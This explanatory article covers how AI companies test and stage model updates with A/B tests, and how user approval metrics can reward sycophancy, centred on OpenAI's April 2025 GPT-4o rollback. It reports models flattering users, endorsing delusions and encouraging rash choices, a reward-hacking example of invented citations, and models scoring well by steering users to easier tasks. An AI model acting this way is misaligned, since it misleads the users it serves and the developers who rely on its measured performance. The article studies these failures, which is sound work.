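# Staged rollout and A/B testing of AI model updates, and how short-term user feedback can mislead developers

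## How a model update is made and released

Companies that run AI chatbots keep updating their models, and they often test an update on a small share of users before deciding whether to release it. In April 2025, this method misled OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. Users who tried a new version of its GPT-4o model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. The company then found that the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and rash decisions, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI described these events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

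The fault in that version is called sycophancy, which means pleasing users with agreement, praise or validation at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might tell a user that a business plan with an obvious flaw is brilliant. Sycophancy is hard to test for because the company measures the reactions of the same users the chatbot flatters.

### What can change under one name

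A chatbot's answers come from a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating which piece is likely to come next. Those estimates depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set through training. The answers also depend on the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the company places before the conversation, and on the software that runs the model. A model update is a change to any of these that alters how a deployed model answers users. The product often keeps the same name after an update.

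New weights are the most thorough kind of change. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying users of ChatGPT's ordinary chat window a retrained GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that Work and Codex, the parts of the product for longer tasks and for programming, would keep the earlier model. Two different models therefore shared a name. The system card for the release (the technical safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), labeled them "July" and "August".

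The system prompt is text that the company puts ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing it requires no training. In January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Even a line or two can make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that capped most final answers at 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problems. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, saw a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction four days after shipping it.

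Serving software sends each request to a machine, picks the next word from the model's estimates, and sets how long the model may reason before it answers. In August 2025, a serving misconfiguration caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed that fault and two others to infrastructure alone. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting in the same update, and fixed this on 4 February.

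To users, all of these changes look alike, because they notice only that the chatbot seems different. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) described users reporting very different symptoms in March and April 2026, none of which came from the model's weights. In both of its accounts, Anthropic admitted that it could not distinguish the early complaints from users' usual ones.

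### Post-training

Developers begin building a model with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. To update GPT-4o, OpenAI would repeat post-training, which it described as having two steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect ideal responses written by people or existing models, then adjust the model's weights so that its answers become more like them. The method depends on having good answers to imitate.

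Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write the perfect answer. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The cycle repeats with other prompts. Someone still has to decide what earns a high rating.

A reward signal is a score used to train a model. OpenAI combines several, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave). Developers give each signal a weight, and the relative weights shape the resulting model. No signal captures its purpose perfectly, so a model can learn to score well in a way that defeats that purpose, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a scoring program favours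 answers with citations, a model may learn to invent citations.

An update usually combines several changes. OpenAI says it tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then merges them into one candidate for evaluation. By May 2025 the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

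Merging saves time and money because developers don't have to run a full round of tests for every adjustment. But adjustments that test well separately may not work well together, and when a merged candidate behaves badly, the developers have to work out which adjustment or pair of adjustments is responsible. With five adjustments, there are ten possible pairs. Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem with the Claude Code prompt. The limit on length did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and to discover this Anthropic had to run ablations, in which engineers remove one line at a time and measure the effect.

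### From candidate to release

In May 2025, OpenAI described the checks that a merged candidate model went through at the time. It gave no strict order for the early checks, except that the test on users came after the safety checks.

Offline evaluation means testing a candidate model on stored or synthetic prompts before users receive its answers. OpenAI's evaluation sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. These tests are quick to repeat and expose no users to bad answers. OpenAI describes them as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one the developer cares about. The share of answers that get a thumbs-up is also a proxy, used to estimate whether the answers helped, but it is misleading whenever users like bad advice.

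In addition to these scores, OpenAI used hands-on testing by experts. Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well talked to each candidate, looking for problems that automated tests and user experiments might miss. OpenAI staff called these sessions "vibe checks". They produce judgements, such as a sense that the tone has shifted, which are hard to weigh against scores when the two disagree.

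Safety evaluations had more formal power, because many of them could block a launch until someone resolved a failure. These tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though OpenAI also examined how the model answered questions about suicide or health. For models at the frontier of capability, the company checked whether the release might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it had people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red teaming). Its tests for hallucination (confident invention) and deception served mainly to track progress over time, and a poor result did not usually hold up a launch. The sequence contained no specific test for sycophancy.

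A candidate that looked like an improvement then went to real users in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares measured outcomes. OpenAI compared user feedback, meaning what users express or reveal in the product, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, emoji reactions and return visits. Careful experimenters add guardrail metrics, measures that must not get worse by more than a set margin, however good the main result is. For example, a version with a better thumbs-up rate might still fail if its factual error rate rose by more than half a percentage point.

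OpenAI wrote only that the test involved "a small number of our users". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a test on even one per cent of them would have reached five million.

After the A/B test, people inside the company decide whether to launch. If they do, the company usually uses a staged rollout, releasing the new version to growing shares of users with a chance to stop at each step. The stages can pass quickly. OpenAI started rolling out its April 2025 GPT-4o update on a Thursday, finished on Friday, and monitored early usage over the next two days. If a release goes wrong, the company can do a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch.

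### Terms that are easy to confuse

A/B tests, canary releases and staged rollouts all give a new version to only some users. People in the industry use the terms loosely, but the methods are easiest to tell apart by their purpose.

An A/B test compares versions to find out which is better. Users are assigned to versions at random so that the groups differ only by chance and by the version they receive. A sufficiently large difference in outcomes then suggests that the version caused it. A canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, is the first small stage of a rollout. Engineers watch it for crashes, slow responses, garbled text and similar signs that the new version is broken. A staged rollout limits how many people a fault reaches, provided that someone is watching and that the stages last long enough for the fault to show. It does not by itself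 show whether a version is better or broken.

Suppose a company has two flawed candidate updates. One inserts Thai characters into English answers, and the other tells every user that their idea is wonderful. A canary release has a fair chance of catching the first if the fault is common enough. (One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 initially affected about 0.8% of requests to a single model, which is easy to miss in a small group.) The flattering version responds promptly in clean English, so it triggers no alerts, and it may well win the A/B test. A slow rollout would then do little more than reduce the number of people it flatters in the first week, unless someone had thought to check for flattery.

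Developers can also use shadow testing before any user sees the new version. The company copies real requests to the candidate while users continue to receive answers from the old model, and engineers or grading programs examine the candidate's answers. The requests are more realistic than stored prompts, and a bad answer harms nobody. The method is limited in conversations because a user's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so from that point on the candidate is continuing an exchange it did not begin. If the model can send emails or edit files, engineers also have to keep the candidate's actions from taking effect.

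Shadow testing also produces no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices or return visits. This would be a serious drawback in an ordinary product test, but it is partly an advantage when testing for sycophancy, because flattery cannot win over users who never read it. Someone still has to recognise the flattery in the answers. Neither OpenAI's May 2025 list of checks nor Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem includes shadow testing, so these documents do not show whether either company uses it.

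### What OpenAI and Anthropic have described since

The ordinary process Anthropic described in September 2025 resembles OpenAI's. Engineers rely on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, carry out spot checks, and deploy to small canary groups first. After the Claude Code complaints of 2026, the company also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt. Any change that might make the model less intelligent would also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", during which it runs for a while before the company treats it as safe. The promise suggests that some changes had reached users without these precautions.

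OpenAI's recent rollouts have often followed subscription plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 began reaching paying customers in the chat window on 7 October 2026 and was to reach the free and low-cost plans from the next day, while GPT-6.1 Sol started with subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. Releasing a model by plan limits exposure, but it is a poor substitute for an experiment because paying and non-paying users differ in ways unrelated to the model. Political considerations can also affect who gets a model first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government.

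Documentation has improved since the spring of 2025, when OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update too subtle to announce proactively. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) followed 24 days later. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's safety reports, now lists addenda for individual updates, including one for the version of GPT-6 Luna that free users received on 29 October 2026.

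OpenAI wanted that update to give shorter answers and flatter users less. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, in the safety report published the same day, the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. On OpenAI's set of health questions, the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The release note gave no comparative results on flattery, as the technology site Mixed had pointed out, so outsiders could not check whether the update had delivered its main benefit.

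The numbers behind launch decisions are even harder to find. OpenAI's May 2025 account does not give the share of users in its A/B tests, how long the tests ran, how large a difference counted as a success, or how much weight each reward signal carried. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem does not give the size of its canary groups or how long engineers watched them. Both accounts describe the kinds of checks the companies ran, but not how bad a result had to be to stop a release.

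## What an A/B test of a model can and cannot show

The size of an A/B test limits how small a change it can detect, and OpenAI has not published the size of its April 2025 test. A test can also miss harm if too few users suffer it for the difference to stand out from chance, if the company doesn't measure it, or if small gains for most users cancel out severe losses for a few in the average.

### Random assignment

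Users differ in ways that affect how they rate a chatbot. If a company gave a new version to volunteers and they clicked thumbs-up more often, their enthusiasm for new products might be the reason. Random assignment removes that explanation because it makes the two groups, or arms, similar on average in age, patience, mood and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. The software stores each user's group, so someone who returns the next day gets the same version.

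The basic result of an A/B test is a difference in means. If 3.2% of users in the new arm click thumbs-up, compared with 3.0% in the old arm, the estimated effect is 0.2 percentage points. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) gives two conditions under which this estimate is right on average: everyone in an arm must receive the same version, and one user's version must not affect another user's outcome. The second condition can fail when colleagues share a chatbot's answers.

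The testing software can also go wrong. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, drew on thousands of tests at Microsoft, many of them on its search engine, Bing. They recommend continuous A/A tests, in which both arms get the same version. If the system keeps finding differences between the arms, it is broken. They also warn against reusing the same groups of users in later tests. After a bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later, so a new test on the same groups would have started with unequal arms.

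Companies run these tests partly because experts are poor at predicting which changes will help. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve. Kohavi and colleagues also cite rougher figures from other companies. About 10% of Google's 12,000 or so experiments in 2009 led to business changes, and Netflix considered 90% of what it tried to be wrong. Experts can miss big successes too. Kohavi's later textbook, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue so sharply that it set off an alert meant for faults. Repeated tests confirmed the 12% increase, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

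A/B tests can also show when the automated scores that developers use in training a chatbot are misleading. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta updated the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test lasted seven days, and each version typically received 10% of traffic. Meta judged success by engagement breadth (the average share of days on which users engaged) and engagement depth (the average amount of engagement among users who engaged). On prompts from real users, a program trained to predict people's preferences scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time. But the A/B test found almost no change in breadth and a 2.9% fall in depth.

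### How many users a test needs

Two identical versions rarely get identical results, because chance puts a few more users who click often in one arm. The standard error describes how much the measured difference between the arms would typically vary if the company repeated the test with new users. For a yes-or-no outcome with base rate p and n users in each arm, it is about √(2p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the number of users halves it.

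By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. When two versions really perform the same, chance alone produces a difference that large in 5% of tests. Power is the probability that a test reaches significance when there is a real difference of a given size, and experimenters usually aim for 80%. The real difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (A real difference of exactly 1.96 would fall short half the time through bad luck, so the calculation adds another 0.84.)

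Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give the general formula for sample size, which for a yes-or-no outcome reduces to a handy rule:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here d is the change to detect, and 16 is roughly twice the square of 2.8. Suppose a company puts 50,000 users in each arm, and 3% of users click thumbs-up in a week (an invented figure). Solving for d gives 0.00305, or about 0.3 percentage points. The company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 3.3%, a relative change of about 10%. With that rise, about 1,650 users would click in one arm, compared with 1,500 in the other.

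### Harm that is too rare to detect

The same test is far weaker for a harm that affects 0.07% of users in a week. Only about 35 people in each arm would suffer it under the old version. By the same rule, the smallest rise the company could detect with 80% power is about 68%, to 59 people. A fuller calculation, which also accounts for the extra variation that comes with a higher rate, gives 79%.

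The 0.07% is OpenAI's approximate estimate of the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages also show such signs. The example uses only the prevalence among users. OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT caused the signs, and some of these users would presumably have shown them anyway. The company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap.

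| Outcome | Weekly users affected | Expected number in an arm of 50,000 | Smallest detectable rise | Users per arm needed to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up click (illustrative) | 3% | 1,500 | 10% | 52,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent; heightened attachment (each) | 0.15% | 75 | 46% | 1.1 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 35 | 68% | 2.3 million |

Suppose an update raised the 0.07% rate by a fifth. The company would expect 42 affected users in the new arm instead of 35, and its test would have only about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would affect 70,000 more people per week.

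OpenAI has enough users to run a much larger test. A test on 1% of them, split into two arms, could detect a rise of about 10%, but the company would be giving the suspect version to 2.5 million people to find out whether it harmed them.

An A/B test would also have to identify the affected users reliably. As OpenAI explains, when a condition is very rare, even an accurate detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. These false alarms make it harder to compare versions. If half the flagged users were false alarms, a doubling of the real cases would raise the flagged total by only 50%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. Besides measuring real use, it tests models before release on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

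Small tests are also prone to what statisticians call the winner's curse. When power is low, a result has to exaggerate the real effect to reach significance. In the example of the one-fifth increase in harm, the harm would have to appear to rise by nearly half. A 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, found that rounding had minimal or no effect in tests with far more power.

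### Harm that disappears in the average

A difference in means combines all users' scores, so small gains for many users can outweigh a large loss for one. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 users find a new version more pleasant by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, while the score of one user in a mental health crisis drops by 8 points. The average still rises by 0.04 points, and a larger test would only measure that average increase more precisely.

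A company can't directly count the users an update made worse off, because nobody receives both versions at once. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even unlimited data from a randomised test generally can't determine their number. If the old version helps 60% of users and the new one helps 62%, the update may have made nobody worse off. But the old version might also have helped all of the 38% whom the new one fails to help, so the share made worse off could be anywhere from zero to 38%.

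Information about users can narrow the range. Suppose the company knows that a tenth of users are in distress, and that the share the chatbot helps fell from 60% to 44% among them but rose from 60% to 64% among everyone else. The overall figure is still 62%, but the company can now tell that the update left at least 16% of distressed users, or 1.6% of all users, worse off. It can do this only if it can recognise distress and the group is large enough to measure.

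*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023) analyses a technology company's test of a software update whose effects differed by region. A measure of bad user experiences rose sharply in one of eight regions, rose slightly in three, did not change significantly in two, and fell in two. The paper presents a method, CLASH, for stopping a test early when it harms only a minority. CLASH stopped harmful tests more often than an existing method when the minority made up 12.5% or 25% of participants. Even the smaller of those shares is nearly 180 times the share of ChatGPT users with possible psychosis or mania.

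### Harm that nobody measures

An A/B test can't show a model's effect on an outcome the company doesn't record, even if more users are added. OpenAI said that its tests in April 2025 lacked the signals to show in enough detail how sycophantic the new model was.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes Microsoft's attempt to replace the three models behind Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, with one. During development, staff who tried the new model noticed that it sometimes put the right code in the wrong place, often only a line or so away. Neither the automated benchmarks nor the online experiments captured this, although the experiments recorded how many suggestions users accepted, dismissed and kept. The team turned faults found this way into a small set of test cases and ran later candidate models on them first.

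Faulty measurement can also make a change look like an improvement when it isn't. Microsoft once added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. It slowed the page slightly, yet clicks appeared to rise. Web browsers report clicks by sending a small message, and some cancel that message when the user moves to another page. The delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

### Guardrail metrics and non-inferiority margins

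Once a company has decided which harms to measure, it can make launch depend on the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the written rule that the music service Spotify uses for this. In the paper's example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music that people play. Podcast minutes serve as a guardrail, in case people play more music but listen to fewer podcasts. Spotify also watches for any clear deterioration, including in the share of users whose app crashes, and checks that each arm of the test received its intended share of users.

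The guardrail has a non-inferiority margin, the largest decline that the company will tolerate. In a non-inferiority test, a metric passes only if the data rule out a decline larger than this margin. In an ordinary test, a metric passes unless the data show that it got worse, so a test with very few users will pass almost anything.

Suppose again that each arm has 50,000 users, and that 3% of them report a wrong answer in a week. The company will accept a rise of up to 0.3 percentage points. The measured rise is 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from just below zero to about 0.4. An ordinary test would show no significant change, but the update would fail the non-inferiority test because a rise of 0.4 points, which is above the company's limit, remains plausible.

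For rare harms, this at least shows how weak a test is. If the company allowed possible psychosis or mania to rise by no more than a tenth, a harmless update would pass only about 6% of the time with 50,000 users per arm. The company would have to run a bigger test, accept a looser margin or find other evidence.

Microsoft's rule for Copilot was less strict. A candidate model had to show no statistically significant decline in its guardrail metrics. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that meeting this rule does not establish that the old and new models are equivalent. To compensate, the team also looked at the width and direction of each confidence interval, and delayed a release if the results were too uncertain or if staff found unacceptable faults in their own testing.

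### Many metrics and early results

Each additional metric in an A/B test raises the chance of a false positive. If a company tests 20 unrelated metrics at the 5% significance threshold and the new version affects none of them, there is a 64% probability that at least one will show a statistically significant change. A team that launches the new version because of that change is acting on random variation. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

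Correcting for multiple comparisons can change whether an A/B test result is statistically significant. In one Copilot experiment, programmers dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions with the new model and its accompanying software, but the result was no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. Microsoft ordinarily calculated significance without adjusting for the number of metrics or candidate models, and warned that its thresholds therefore did not control false positives across all of them.

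Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company needs to correct for multiple comparisons when success on any single metric is enough to justify a launch. Guardrails that must all pass don't need a stricter threshold, because each added guardrail makes it harder for a bad update to get through. Each one also blocks more good updates. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. To raise that to 80%, the company needs a test large enough to give each guardrail about 96% power.

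Statistical significance is also easy to misread, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes such misinterpretation as rampant. With a 5% threshold, more than 5% of apparent successes can be false. If a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help and the rest do nothing, tests with 80% power would detect about 80 of the good ones. Chance would make about 22 of the others look like significant improvements, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes would be false.

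If a team checks the results of an A/B test five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as they are significant, its false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. The team can avoid this by fixing the length of the test in advance or by using sequential methods, which require stronger evidence at each check.

Early results are especially tempting to act on because they can seem to follow a trend. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from a Microsoft A/A test, in which both groups got the same version. The results look like those of a new feature that starts badly and improves over four days as users get used to it. When a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after three weeks. Stopping early because a version seems harmful is easier to defend, since it spares users a bad update if the harm is real,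 and the company loses a good one if it isn't.

Most of the Copilot experiments ran for one or two weeks, long enough to cover both weekdays and weekends. A test of that length cannot detect an effect that takes longer to appear.

### When a fault improves the numbers

So far we have assumed that the company knows whether a rise in a metric is good or bad. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue. When a bug in one experiment gave users very poor search results, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

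Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and that the advertisements looked more useful beside such bad results. If Microsoft had judged experiments by these numbers, it would have had a reason to make Bing worse. Over time, dissatisfied users would have moved to a competitor.

To find a better measure, the team broke the total number of queries into three factors: the number of users, the visits per user, and the queries per visit. An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each arm. Queries per visit are ambiguous, because a drop may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves visits per user, which the team wanted to increase, reasoning that satisfied people come back.

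Visits per user are hard to measure precisely. A longer test narrows the confidence interval for most metrics, but here the variation between users grew faster than the average number of visits as the weeks passed, so over 31 days the extra data brought almost no gain in precision. Microsoft had to put more users into each arm from the start.

The same difficulties arise with chatbots. A second message may mean that the user is interested or that the first answer was useless, and people may return because a chatbot solved their problem or because it is pleasant company. In Meta's tests, seven of the eight versions released after the product's launch in July 2024 raised engagement, and the largest increase in depth was 19.4%. Random assignment makes it likely that the updates caused these gains, but it can't establish that users were better off. Depth also leaves out people who didn't engage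 at all, so a version that drove away casual users could raise it without making anyone more engaged.

Even success rates can favor the worse model, because users change their requests in response to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Two models help people write emails, and each produces a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. The newer model's drafts are more often excellent, so most of its users go on to try something harder, such as raising a concern about their team's direction. The newer model succeeds on 70% of these harder emails, against 30% for the older model. Yet its average success rate over two rounds is 81.1%, against 86.65% for the older model, because the older model's users mostly stick to easy requests.

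The newer model is at least as good at both kinds of email, but it loses the A/B test. A model can also win the test by steering people towards easier tasks, which raises its success rate. Li recommends that companies report what users asked for in each arm, along with the success rate for each kind of task.

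## Why users reward agreement

Random assignment can show that an update made users more approving, but not why. People tend to enjoy agreement and praise. If they rate a chatbot higher when it takes their side, a company that releases the higher-rated version may be choosing the more flattering one without knowing it.

### Clicks, choices and visits

Users rate a single answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, usually without giving a reason. A thumbs-up might mean that the answer was correct, kind, or just quick.

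In a side-by-side choice, the product shows a user two answers to the same request and the user picks one. Because the same person judges both answers, that person's generosity or strictness matters less. Companies also pay annotators to make such choices for training data. Annotators work from instructions and often have no personal stake in the question, unlike a user who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job.

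Return visits and conversation length also cover users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down. But people don't return or keep talking in order to rate the chatbot, so, as with visits to Bing, the company has to guess what the behaviour means.

Long conversations are even harder to interpret. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and others in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsement may prolong the conversation, or a person deep in a delusion may talk for longer and give the chatbot more chances to agree. Either way, a company that counted long conversations as successes would be including some of these delusional conversations.

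### Who bothers to rate

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to give them. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warned that rated conversations differ from general use and may overrepresent those that went wrong. The mix can also change over time, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations may make up more of the rated conversations.

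A new version can get a higher approval rate without satisfying any more users if it changes who leaves feedback. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied and 2,000 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, there are 80 clicks of each kind, and the approval rate is 50%. Now suppose a friendlier version leaves every user as satisfied as before but makes the satisfied users twice as likely to click. There are now 160 thumbs-up clicks and 80 thumbs-down clicks, so the approval rate rises to 67%.

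An A/B test would correctly show that the new version caused this rise. The company's only mistake would be to conclude that more people were satisfied.

### The argument in five steps

The case that approval leads developers towards sycophancy goes like this:

1. Users approve or disapprove of an answer when they read it.
2. At that moment, they often can't tell whether it is true or will serve them well.
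3. Other things being equal, people give higher ratings to agreement and praise.
4. Approval therefore partly measures how agreeable a chatbot is.
5. A developer who raises approval will also raise agreeableness, unless something else holds it down.

This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot and users aren't foolish. But each step is true only to some extent.

### Judging an answer before using it

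When users compare answers side by side, they usually have to pick one before they can act on it. They can give a thumbs up or down later, so someone who follows a chatbot's advice and regrets it can come back to complain, but many people who regret a decision never reopen the conversation that led to it. Return visits happen later by definition, which gives users some time to discover that the advice was bad.

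How much of an answer's quality a user can judge immediately depends on the subject. A programmer can run the code a chatbot wrote and see whether it works. A person who asks whether to forgive a friend has no such test, and may never find out what would have happened otherwise. Such personal questions are common. In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had used AI for relationship advice.

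Some flattery also contains no false statement for users to catch. Earlier research mostly tested whether models agreed with explicit errors, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues study what they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A user who writes, "I think I did something wrong," might be told that they did what was right for them, which flatters them even though it contradicts what they wrote.

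### Do people prefer agreement?

The early evidence came from records of people choosing between answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful of two responses. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, including whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. In simplified form, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is:

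P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃))

For each feature, x is 1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. The researchers estimate the weights, β, from the data. If the answers tie on every feature, P is 50%. If A has more of a feature with a weight of 0.2 and the answers tie on the rest, P rises to 55%.

People favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal. The formula, which used 23 features, correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in data the researchers had held back. A preference model (a program trained to predict which answer people will prefer) with 52 billion parameters correctly predicted about 72% on the same dataset, so the 23 features captured most of what the larger program could predict.

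These results come from an earlier generation of chatbots. Users are also often right, so a preference for agreement is not always a preference for flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined hh-rlhf and two other collections of human choices, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grading method that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

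How much annotators reward flattery depends on the subject, how valid the user's claim is, how open the user seems to other views, and how the annotators make their choices. A company that looked only at an average across all subjects could easily conclude that it had no problem with flattery.

### The experiments on personal advice

Stored choices can't show that agreement caused the preference, because the two answers also differ in other ways. To test whether it did, researchers have to control how much the chatbot agrees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, which covered 11 models and included three experiments with 2,405 participants.

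The researchers first compared the models with human advisers. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers gave them three sets of prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts. They chose only forum posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. A language model, which the researchers had checked against human raters, then counted how often the answers explicitly affirmed what the user had done.

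| Prompts | How often the human advisers affirmed the user | How often the models did, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher |
| Forum posts whose author was in the wrong | 0%, because of how the researchers chose them | 51% |
| Descriptions of potentially harmful acts | No human rate reported | 47% |

One forum user asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

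The study's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), not a rate 1.49 times the human one. Such a ratio would be impossible to calculate for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero. In the first set of prompts, the human answers came from professional columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, and a user's own friends might have been more forgiving.

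The two experiments in the 2025 preprint tested how 1,604 people responded to such answers. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which other people had judged the main character to be in the wrong. Each then read an AI response that either affirmed the character's actions or agreed with the human verdict. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made one version of the chatbot sycophantic and the other not, and they checked that the sycophantic version affirmed people about as often as leading commercial models did.

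In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher. On a seven-point scale, the estimated differences were 0.64 points for the written conflicts and 0.46 for the live conversations. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They answered immediately afterwards, so it would take a trial lasting weeks to show whether they would come back.

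The same participants became worse judges of their own conduct, at least as measured against outside opinion. After a live conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on the seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. For the written conflicts, participants were 28% less willing.

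This makes it even harder for users to tell whether an answer will serve them. A user who arrives unsure and leaves convinced they were right will naturally think the chatbot gave good advice. Asking that user to think more carefully before rating the advice might not help.

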